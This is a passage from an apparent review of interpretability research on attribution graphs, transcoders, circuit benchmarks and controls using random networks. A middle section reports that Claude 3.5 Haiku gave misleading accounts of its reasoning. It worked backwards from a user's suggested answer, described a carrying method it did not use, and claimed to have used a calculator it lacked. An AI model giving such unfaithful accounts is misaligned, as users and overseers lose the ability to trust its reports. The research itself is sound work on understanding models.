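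A replacement model that often gives a different answer from the original model can't explain the original's answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add error nodes, which contain the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze the attention weights and the denominators used to rescale the residual stream at their values from the original run.

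The local replacement model then reproduces the original model's output exactly, but this match is not evidence that its steps are correct. The match would be just as exact if the transcoder's features were always 0, because the error nodes would supply the MLPs' entire output.

### Calculating an edge

With attention and normalisation frozen, the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

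A(s→t) = a_s × Σ_l d_s,l · J_l · e_t

Here a_s is the source's activation. Each unit of that activation adds the source's decoder vector d_s,l to the residual stream at layer l. The encoder vector e_t is the direction that the target reads. The Jacobian matrix J_l describes how a change at layer l reaches the target through the attention heads and the residual stream. The sum runs over the layers the source writes to before the target reads.

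Suppose a feature on the token "Dallas" has activation 3 and writes to one layer, with decoder vector (1, 2). On the last token of the prompt, an attention head gives "Dallas" half of its attention and copies what it finds there, so J halves both numbers. If the target's encoder vector is (2, −0.5), the edge is

3 × ½ × (1 × 2 + 2 × (−0.5)) = 1.5

The target's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. If another feature contributes −0.4 and an error node 0.6, the total is 1.7, which is also the target's activation if it exceeds the threshold. The graph accounts for all of the 1.7, but 0.6 comes from the error node, which nobody can interpret. The graph also treats the ½ as fixed and doesn't show why the head attended to "Dallas".

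### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm keeps only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. It takes the absolute value of every edge, scales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, and multiplies the results along each path. For example, if the output receives +3 from P and −1 from Q, and Q receives all its input from R, then P has an influence of 0.75 and Q and R have 0.25 each. If M is the matrix of scaled edges, the influence over paths of every length is

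M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues measure what is left with a completeness score, roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from nodes in the graph rather than from errors or removed nodes. For a prompt in which the model completes an invented acronym, the trade-off was as follows.

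| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

People then sort the remaining nodes into groups called supernodes. In another acronym prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for completing "NDAG", so the three features become one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no method that could produce all the groupings they needed. They also didn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the final diagrams account for, because they deliberately left out necessary but obvious features, such as those that recognise a maths problem.

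### What an intervention can test

To test a graph, researchers change a group of features in the original model, usually by multiplying their activations by −1 or a more negative number. In the acronym example, multiplying the "say _A" group by −1 hardly affected the answer, but multiplying it by −5 did. Ameisen and colleagues suspect they need such strong interventions because their features capture only part of each mechanism. They also usually try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. Using strong interventions and selecting the layers this way both make it easier for a test to succeed.

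If the graph contains the path A → B → C, its prediction that suppressing A will lower B is almost certain to succeed, because with attention frozen the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge from A to B. Only the effects on C and on the model's answer really test the graph. For this reason, the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) treats changes in the answer as the most important evidence.

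Ameisen and colleagues also ran a more systematic test, ablating every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. They then made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore a good guide to which features affect each other, but not to the size of effects many layers later.

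### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together promote "say Austin". The graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin".

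Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals. The researchers also ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the "California" features. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" on the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, although those that weren't US states needed stronger activations.

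The swap is good evidence because features from one prompt produced a specific, predictable answer in another. It shows that Haiku can use a representation of the state to select the capital, which is a reasonable meaning of "two-step reasoning". Arora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Llama using groups of neurons. But the swap doesn't show how much of Haiku's normal preference for "Austin" comes through its representation of Texas and how much through the direct route.

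### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Another prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues traced "rabbit" backwards and found that, although Haiku produces one token at a time, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. Features for the rhyming sound had activated them.

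Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line ending in "habit", with different words leading up to it. The researchers also suppressed the features for both candidate words and activated a "green" feature from another poem, at one token at a time. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. Across 25 poems, activating a "rabbit" or "green" feature made the line end in the chosen word 70% of the time.

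These experiments show that Haiku sometimes represents a possible last word in advance, and that this representation affects both the last word and some of the words before it. Lindsey and colleagues call this planning and say that the model considers several possibilities. The evidence does not establish that it considers them. Two candidates were active together, but the rhyme could activate every suitable word, with the model then writing the most active one. Nothing in the graph shows the model comparing the lines that each word would produce.

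Activating these features also overrode other constraints, such as rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", activating the "green" feature produced a line ending in "green". One of the successes listed for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so that feature may represent the animal as much as the word. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the transcoder failed to capture such features in the other poems, or the model doesn't always choose a word in advance.

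### Adding 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Haiku shows parallel routes that together produce the answer, 95. One route estimates the sum, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. Another route finds the last digit, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activating one for "the sum ends in 5".

The labels here are unusually reliable because Ameisen and colleagues recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They used these records to correct labels based on ordinary text, which had led them to mistake the "6 plus 9" feature for the one that detects a sum ending in 5.

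They also explain why the intermediate feature is needed. A feature whose input adds separate contributions from the two numbers can't detect a sum of 5 in one step. Its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. So if 1+4 and 2+3 both activate it, at least one of 1+3 and 2+4 must also activate it, even though neither equals 5. A single unit can't compute XOR for the same reason.

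When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would give 92. Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading much into such patterns. Lindsey and colleagues report a more convincing test. The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the model could obtain the citation's publication year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" features with "9 plus 9" features, the model predicted 1998.

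When asked how it had found 95, Haiku wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for its answer to that version of the question contained the same kinds of features as before, with no sign of carrying. Haiku's explanation therefore describes a correct way to get the answer, but not the mechanism the researchers found.

Lindsey and colleagues call the intermediate features a lookup table, but they may look like one partly because of the transcoder. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues discussed this problem later in 2025 in a joint review by researchers from five organizations, citing evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. A transcoder limited to a few features at a time can break this smooth structure into many separate cases. Similarly, a table listing where a clock hand ends up after every pair of turns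 would give the right answers without showing that the hand rotates. The interventions are stronger evidence that the model handles size and last digit separately than that it stores a table.

### Written reasoning that works backwards

Language models often write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Lindsey and colleagues examined a case in which a user asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

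In the graph, the 4 from the user's hint and the 5 from the next step activate features for dividing 4 by 5, and these promote 0.8. Suppressing any of these groups of features made the answer 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's written steps ended at the new answer. In a comparison problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph passed through the square root of 64, and changing the hint didn't change the result.

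The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, so 0.8 is correct to one decimal place, and checking the number would not have revealed where it came from. Changing the hint shows, without a graph, that the answer depends on the hint. The graph adds the particular operation, a division that doesn't appear in Haiku's written steps.

Lindsey and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They have good evidence that the model computed the intermediate value from the suggested answer, although its written reasoning presented the opposite order. The word "motivated" implies that the model had a reason for doing this, but the graph doesn't contain one. The graph can't show why the model used the hint, because it doesn't explain where the attention heads attend.

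In a third case, without a hint, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation. This is weaker evidence than finding the division, since the graph misses parts of the model where a calculation could take place.

### Missing attention, inactive features and errors

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published cases from these successes. They had no formal standard for "satisfying", so the figure is rough.

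Many failures of attribution graphs involve attention, because the graphs don't show why an attention head attends to a particular word. For example, when a story that mentions "Aunt Sally" later reaches the word "Aunt" again, Haiku predicts "Sally". Its graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that an attention head attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise shows the model copying the letter B but not how it recognised 1945 as correct.

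In principle, features can explain attention too. A head decides how much to attend to an earlier token by multiplying a sum of contributions from the current token by a sum from the earlier one. If the sums are q1 + q2 and k1 + k2, the product is

q1k1 + q1k2 + q2k1 + q2k2

so each pair of features receives part of the score. With 100 active features on each token, there are 10,000 pairs. By the time of the joint review, researchers had proposed an extension of attribution graphs that accounts for attention, but nobody had yet reproduced it on open models.

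The graphs also leave out inactive features. In network A, on the input (1,0), the graph would contain only the edge of +1 from h1 to y. It would omit the inactive unit h2, although y would be 0 instead of 1 if h2 contributed −1. Lindsey and colleagues encountered this problem when they studied what determines whether Haiku answers a question. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The researchers found this by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. The graph for Jordan alone would not have shown the suppressed features.

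Ameisen and colleagues tried to find relations that hold across prompts by studying the fixed weights between features. Many large weights link features that are never active together, so these weights have no effect in practice. To filter them out, the researchers multiply each weight V from feature i to feature j by a measure of co-activation:

E[a_i·a_j] / E[a_j] × V

where E is the average over a large body of text. The result is easier to interpret, but it misses successful inhibition. If i always prevents j from being active, the average of a_i·a_j is 0, and the formula removes the connection however large V is.

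Narrow features make it even harder to recognise the same mechanism in a second prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Grouping features by hand hides this problem in a single diagram but doesn't show whether the model uses the same mechanism on two prompts.

Error nodes can also block the analysis completely. Haiku refused a request written in scrambled letters for malicious code, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its source.

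### Replications on open models

By the time of the joint review, several groups had rebuilt the method, and users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the public website Neuronpedia. In Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker model than Haiku, a graph for the Dallas question again contained "Texas" features followed by "say Austin" features, as well as a direct route. This is evidence that the result doesn't depend on one company's private model, although several of the original researchers took part in the review.

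Other graphs led to new experiments. A small Llama model has features that track where clauses end. In "Because the suspect changed the file", these features help determine whether "the file" is the object of "changed" or the subject of the next clause. Changing these features altered how the model continued the sentence.

Goodfire applied the method to GPT-2 and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", a task that researchers had already studied by patching. It found features that respond only to years ending in numbers close to 11 and promote larger numbers. It also found features that promote large numbers regardless of the starting year, and one that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. These findings differ somewhat from the earlier account from patching, and Goodfire thinks the features are probably narrow because of the way sparse transcoders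 are trained.

The review also compared kinds of transcoder on GPT-2, using 260 prompts. It measured how much of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt's tokens instead of starting at an error node. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better than separate ones for each layer, even with similar numbers of parameters. Further training brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's but did not make the graphs more complete by this measure.

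### A stricter test of planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning in a way that experiments can test. To plan, a model must have a representation of a future word or concept that causes it both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write a context that prepares for the word (backward planning). Predicting a future word from the activations is not enough to show planning, because one could do this even for a model that always outputs the same word.

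Five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters completed prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", a model has to factor in the word "accountant" before writing it. On examples that required "an", the largest model chose it more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always chose "a".

In the graphs, "accountant" features promoted "an", partly through other features. Ablating such features made "an" less likely in examples that the models got right. Multiplying them by 5 made "an" more likely in examples that the models got wrong, while multiplying random features did not. Neither intervention had much effect on examples requiring "a", presumably because the models output "a" by default. The effects were much weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, so the "accountant" features don't only add directly to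 the score for "an".

Preparing one word ahead is a modest form of planning. To test planning more like that in the rabbit poem, Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first lines of 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a proper rhyme. They then suppressed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and activated those for another couplet's rhyming sound. The larger models rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

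They tested for backward planning by removing the last word from two versions of the second line, one written normally and one written under the intervention. The model then completed both with the new rhyme still active. If it had prepared for the new rhyme when writing under the intervention, it should have produced that rhyme more often in that version. It did so about equally often in both, so there was little sign of backward planning. The graphs suggest a simpler process, in which the model recognises that a line is nearly over, attends back to the first line and retrieves the sound.

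Hanna and Ameisen found some features in the larger models that prepare short phrases. For example, activating a feature for "night" while a model continued a children's story could produce "in the night". Such features appeared in only a small minority of the couplets.

These results don't contradict the finding in Haiku, which is a different model. In the rabbit example, the planned word changed the words before it, so the example meets both conditions. The new test is more demanding than counting how often a line ends in an activated word, because a model can reach that word without preparing for it. Planning in one task is also poor evidence of planning in another, since the Qwen model that prepared for "accountant" usually didn't prepare for a rhyme.

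### Graphs for models that read images

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Gemma-3-4B, which accepts pictures and text. The researchers trained a transcoder for each of the model's 34 layers on a mixture of text, captioned photographs and questions about images. A feature on part of an image is harder to name than one on a word, so they looked at the pictures that activated each image feature most and at maps of where the image encoder attended. For a graph involving a sea otter, they added 30 more pictures of sea otters to make the labels clearer. Computing the activations needed to label about 1,000 features in one graph took 20 hours on a high-end processor, and they still had to assemble the circuit by hand.

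In their main example, Yang and colleagues paired a picture of Mars with the text "This is the planet". They suppressed visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated features for Earth, taken from the graph of another picture. The later features and the answer then changed to Earth. This closely resembles the swap of Texas for California, but they made the change in a replacement model, in which transcoders had taken the place of the MLPs. The result confirms the graph's description of the replacement model but does not show whether the original model would respond the same way.

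Yang and colleagues also used a graph to suggest why the model says that a pictured hand with six fingers has five. Features for an ordinary hand strongly activate features for "five", while features for "six" stay weak, even though the model has other features that can take part in counting. This explanation is plausible, but in image arithmetic they found it difficult to distinguish features that carry out a calculation from features that only represent its result. They judged the interventions by inspection, without a quantitative evaluation, so it isn't clear how often such explanations would correctly predict the model's answers to other pictures.

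## Tests on networks with a known or planted mechanism

Nobody knows the complete, correct attribution graph for Haiku's answer about Dallas, so researchers can only test parts of a proposed one. If they build a network to work in a particular way, they can check an explanation against the design. They have to control the mechanism as well as the training data. When Tsang and colleagues trained networks on data from a known formula, some of the networks seem to have fitted it in a different way.

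### Compiling a mechanism or training it in

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a tool that compiles readable code into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network used for language models. For example, a program might compute, at each letter, the fraction of letters so far that are x. A transformer can do this by first assigning 1 to every x and 0 to every other letter. An attention head then averages these numbers by attending equally to all the letters so far. On "xbx", the outputs are 1, ½ and ⅔.

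A compiled network's mechanism is known with certainty, but the network is unlike a trained one. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero and that none of its features are in superposition. A method could therefore work on compiled networks and fail on trained ones, or the reverse.

Gupta and colleagues instead trained new transformers to follow a given circuit. They assign each step of the circuit to an attention head or MLP in the new network. During training, they take a step's value from one input and patch it into the circuit's run on another, make the same patch in the assigned part of the network, and penalise any difference between the two outputs. This existing method does not prevent the unassigned parts of the network from also affecting the output.

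For example, suppose the circuit has one step, which computes 3x + 2. The network outputs u1 + u2 + u3, where u1 = 3x + 2 is assigned to that step, u2 = x and u3 = −x. On x = 1 the output is 5. Patching u1 from x = 2 gives 8, as the circuit requires, so training doesn't penalize the network. But patching u2 from x = 2 changes the output from 5 to 6, although u2 isn't supposed to affect it. Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty for changes of this kind, which pushes the network to do the whole computation in the assigned parts.

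Of the 86 networks in their collection, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for choosing between the names Mary and John. In tests of five search methods, Conmy and colleagues' automated search, ACDC, clearly beat a method that learns which heads and MLPs to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Attribution patching did poorly with a single gradient, but with averaged gradients it did about as well as ACDC. The known answer covers only which heads and MLPs take part and what each passes on, not how each computes its result, so tests on these networks can't show whether neurons or sparse features describe that computation better.

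### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark with two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding where a model represents a given variable. It uses four ordinary language models (GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B) and a small transformer trained, in the way just described, to choose between two names. Only the small transformer has a known circuit.

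In the circuit track, the tasks are choosing between two names, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, and answering two kinds of multiple-choice question, one about the colours of objects and one about school science. A method scores the model's connections by importance. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1% of them, then the top 0.2%, and so on up to the whole model, and replaces everything else with activations from a fixed alternative prompt. It computes the faithfulness f of each circuit with the formula that Marks and colleagues used, and summarises all sizes in two scores:

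CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here k is the share of connections kept, from 0 to 1. If f is 1.5 for every circuit up to half the model's size and 1 for larger ones, CPR is 1.25 and CMD is 0.25. When a circuit favors the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, CPR increases, while CMD counts the excess as an error. CMD is therefore better for scoring an explanation of the model.

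For the transformer with a known circuit, the benchmark uses the AUC to measure how well a method ranks the circuit's connections above the others.

| Method | AUC on the known circuit (higher is better) | CMD for GPT-2 small on the names task (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Attribution patching with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching with alternative prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 |
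| The same, with gradients averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes, which use no interventions | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that averaging gradients over inputs works best overall, mainly because it did well on the ordinary models. On the known circuit it did no better than information flow routes, which had a much worse CMD on GPT-2 small. Small differences in AUC mean little here, since random scores should give about 0.5 and gave 0.44. But exact patching had the best CMD in the table and the worst AUC. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its performance suffered because it is slow, and so was run on fewer examples, and because it tests connections one at a time. The contrast is a reason to be wary of treating a good CMD as evidence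 that a method has found the right connections, though it isn't proof, because CMD and AUC were measured on different models.

In the other track, the researcher starts with a hypothesis about the steps of the computation. For addition, the hypothesis is that the model represents whether to carry a 1. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry, and 30 + 47 doesn't. If we copy only the carry from the second sum into the first, the hypothesis predicts the answer 32 instead of 42. A method selects candidate features for the carry, and its score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

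The table shows scores averaged over layers. "Learned directions" come from a method that uses the hypothesis to train directions in activation space. For neurons and SAE features, another method uses the hypothesis only to choose among existing units.

| Variable | Model | Learned directions | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | Gemma 2 2B | 75 | 66 | 64 |
| Country of a city | Gemma 2 2B | 57 | 53 | 49 |
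| Position of the correct answer to a science question | Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 69 | 55 |
| Carry in addition | Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 38 |

SAE features were generally no better than neurons, and sometimes clearly worse, which counts against the claim that an SAE finds better units for these variables. However, the benchmark's "neurons" are the individual numbers in the residual stream, not the MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues studied, so the result doesn't show that MLP neurons are better than sparse features. Directions that mix several of these numbers still did better than individual numbers.

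The ground truth is not known for any variable in this track. Scores for finding the carry variable in Gemma were at chance, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not have one. The graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no sign of carrying either. If Llama adds in a similar way, even a perfect method would score low, and a high score would be a false positive.

### The 2025 shared task

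*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes ten new methods that four teams entered in the benchmark and reports no clear winner. One team combined four circuit searches by averaging their scores. This gave a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 small on the names task, compared with 1.85 for gradients averaged over inputs. Another team recalculated each connection's score on many resamples of the training data and removed connections whose effect kept changing sign. Its CMD was among the best on most tasks it entered, but for Llama on the questions about colours it was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 to 0.16 of the earlier attribution methods.

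They list no result on the known circuit for any of the new searches. The gains therefore show that the searches find higher-scoring circuits under the benchmark's ablations, but not that they identify the model's real connections more accurately.

The new methods for finding variables allowed nonlinear combinations of activations. In Llama, this raised the score for a city's continent from 75 to 84 and for its country from 58 to 70, but didn't help with the carry. Arad and colleagues caution that a method this flexible might learn to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. A network without the variable would be a useful control, since a high score there would show that the method had computed it.

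### Transcoders that take a different route

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* studies how GPT-2 small predicts the end year of a war that began in 1711. The features of a cross-layer transcoder differed somewhat from the neurons that earlier patching work had found. Goodfire measured each feature's effect on every possible end year for about 100 start years, and one influential feature promoted small numbers, although the task requires larger ones. Goodfire suggests that choosing features from a single prompt may have let in irrelevant ones, and that looking at each feature alone may hide how they work together. The earlier account was only a partial reconstruction, so the mismatch doesn't show which account is wrong.

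For a test with a certain answer, Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a network that takes the absolute value of each input:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder recovered this mechanism almost exactly on random, mostly zero inputs. Olah then changed the data so that 5% of it was a single repeated input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature that detects this input and outputs the whole answer, although the network has no such feature. Training favoured it because the sparsity penalty is smaller for one active feature than for three.

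One such feature would be ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2), writing to all three outputs. On the repeated input it equals 1, so the outputs are correct. If x1 falls to 0.9, the network lowers only y1, but this feature lowers y1, y2 and y3 to 0.9. Olah therefore penalized differences between the network and the transcoder in how each output responds to small changes in each input. This removed the false feature but left some others slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where superposition makes these responses noisier.

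A transcoder for a single layer can depart from the model only within that layer, because it has to reproduce the layer's actual output. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom, since an early feature can write the results of later layers directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem with a network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four units:

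e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one unit, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Instead, four of its early features, each activated by one of the four combinations that make the statement true, wrote the final answer directly. Using a separate transcoder for each layer preserved the intermediate step.

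The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. The usual penalty depends on the length of a feature's output directions when they are joined into one vector. If a feature writes equally strongly to four layers, that length is √4 = 2 times the length of one direction, while the lengths for four separate features would add up to 4 times the length of one. So once a feature is active, using it to produce the outputs of later layers as well adds little to the penalty.

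A single layer is enough to compute this function, so one could reply that the transcoder's version is a legitimate way to do it. ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) and the three similar features for the other true combinations add up to i for all inputs between −1 and 1, not only for the 16 in the data. But this only shows that the outputs match. In the real network, the second layer takes e, f, g and h as inputs, and cutting the link between the layers destroys the result, yet the transcoder's graph shows no such link.

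A stronger objection is that a lookup table is easy to learn for 16 inputs but may be impractical for the inputs of a language model. The paper does report that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes imply sharply different mechanisms for the same behaviour in real models, but without a known answer it can't show which is right. In the Dallas example, swapping Texas for California in the original model supports an intermediate step that the cross-layer transcoder did find. The direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" is less well supported, because it could represent a shortcut in the model or steps that the transcoder skipped.

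### Training a model with few connections

Researchers can also train a network so that its mechanism should be easier to find, rather than planting one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few input and output connections.

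They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct answer. They held everything outside the circuit at its average activation over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same overall prediction error. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the rest of the model couldn't easily do the tasks without it.

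The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One number in the residual stream is positive after either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to predict the matching closing mark. This fully explains a relation between features, including why the head attends where it does, which attribution graphs don't explain.

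A circuit for closing lists detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over the text so far, and closes two lists at once if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets among 5 tokens give an average of 0.4, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than the 0.2 from a single bracket among 5. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and the intact network did make this mistake. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment made it mistake a flat list for a nested one, which also follows from the averaging.

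Gao and colleagues closely studied three circuits, chosen because the circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Two of the three were harder to separate from the rest of the model. For example, the few channels in the main part of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Some concepts in the more complex circuits were still spread over several nodes that also had other roles.

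A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability. At a fixed size, a sparser model has smaller circuits but makes worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not yet keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce models as capable as the best dense ones.

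A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70M. This extends the earlier result beyond a few hand-picked circuits, but it also suggests that dense models lack the property that makes sparse ones easy to interpret.

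### From built networks to ordinary ones

Gupta and colleagues tested whether their networks behave like ordinary ones. For 11 tasks, they also trained a network in the usual way and ablated the parts that ACDC rejected at different thresholds. Accuracy changed more as it did in the networks trained to follow a circuit than as it did in the compiled ones. This is a reason to trust the circuit-trained networks more for comparing circuit searches. But each of them performs only one task and has too few features for superposition, so success on them doesn't show that a method can separate superposed features in a layer of a language model.

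To connect their sparse models directly to a dense one, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP block. Training also rewards the pair for matching the dense model's output when a run switches between the models partway through. To test a bridge, they changed the sparse model's activation for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar change to a feature for lines of code that end in a colon had a weaker effect.

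These two interventions show that the dense model responds to the translated features roughly as expected from their labels. They don't show that it combines the features as the sparse model does, since Olah's transcoder also matched a layer's output but used a mechanism the layer didn't have.

The bracket circuit provides evidence of transfer without a bridge, because dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, although nobody had designed them to count brackets by averaging. They may use the same method, but any mechanism whose signal weakens as the text gets longer would cause the same failure.

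## Random networks, repeated runs and rival explanations

Nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary trained network, but researchers can check their explanation methods. They can apply a method to a network that has learned nothing, where a convincing explanation would be a false positive. They can also repeat the analysis from a different random start, or look for a rival explanation that passes the same tests.

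### Scrambling the weights

Many of these checks follow a 2018 test of saliency maps by Adebayo and colleagues. They found that the maps can still look plausible after random numbers replace the network's weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts. If a map of the evidence for "dog" looks the same before and after the replacement, it can't depend on what the network learned about dogs. A map that only traces outlines would look sensible for almost any network, because the dog's outline is already in the photograph.

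The salmon in the title comes from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead fish in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of every 1,000 such tests come out positive by chance.

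*The Dead Salmons* repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, using entirely random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns of activation correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss, because words like "great" and "awful" produce different activations even in a random network. The activations therefore do contain information the probe can use, but this doesn't show that the network had learned to detect opinions.

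The remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones instead of with chance. If a method scores higher on the trained network than on all B random versions, the probability of this happening by luck is 1/(B + 1). With 20 random versions, this is 1/21, or just under 5%. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers, or use a partly trained copy to see whether a finding depends on the later stages of training.

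### Sparse features from random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on several versions of the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions had random weights, either saved before training or drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. As a control, they also ran the trained model with each word replaced by a new random vector every time it appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation.

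A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE and used the labels to judge whether highlighted words in a text were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model, the label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. The SAEs also often rebuilt the activations of random models about as well as those of trained ones.

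The labels for the random models can be correct. The word "dog" produces similar activations each time it appears, even in a random network, so an SAE can learn a "dog" feature and a language model can label it as such. But the feature reflects the input text rather than anything the network learned to compute.

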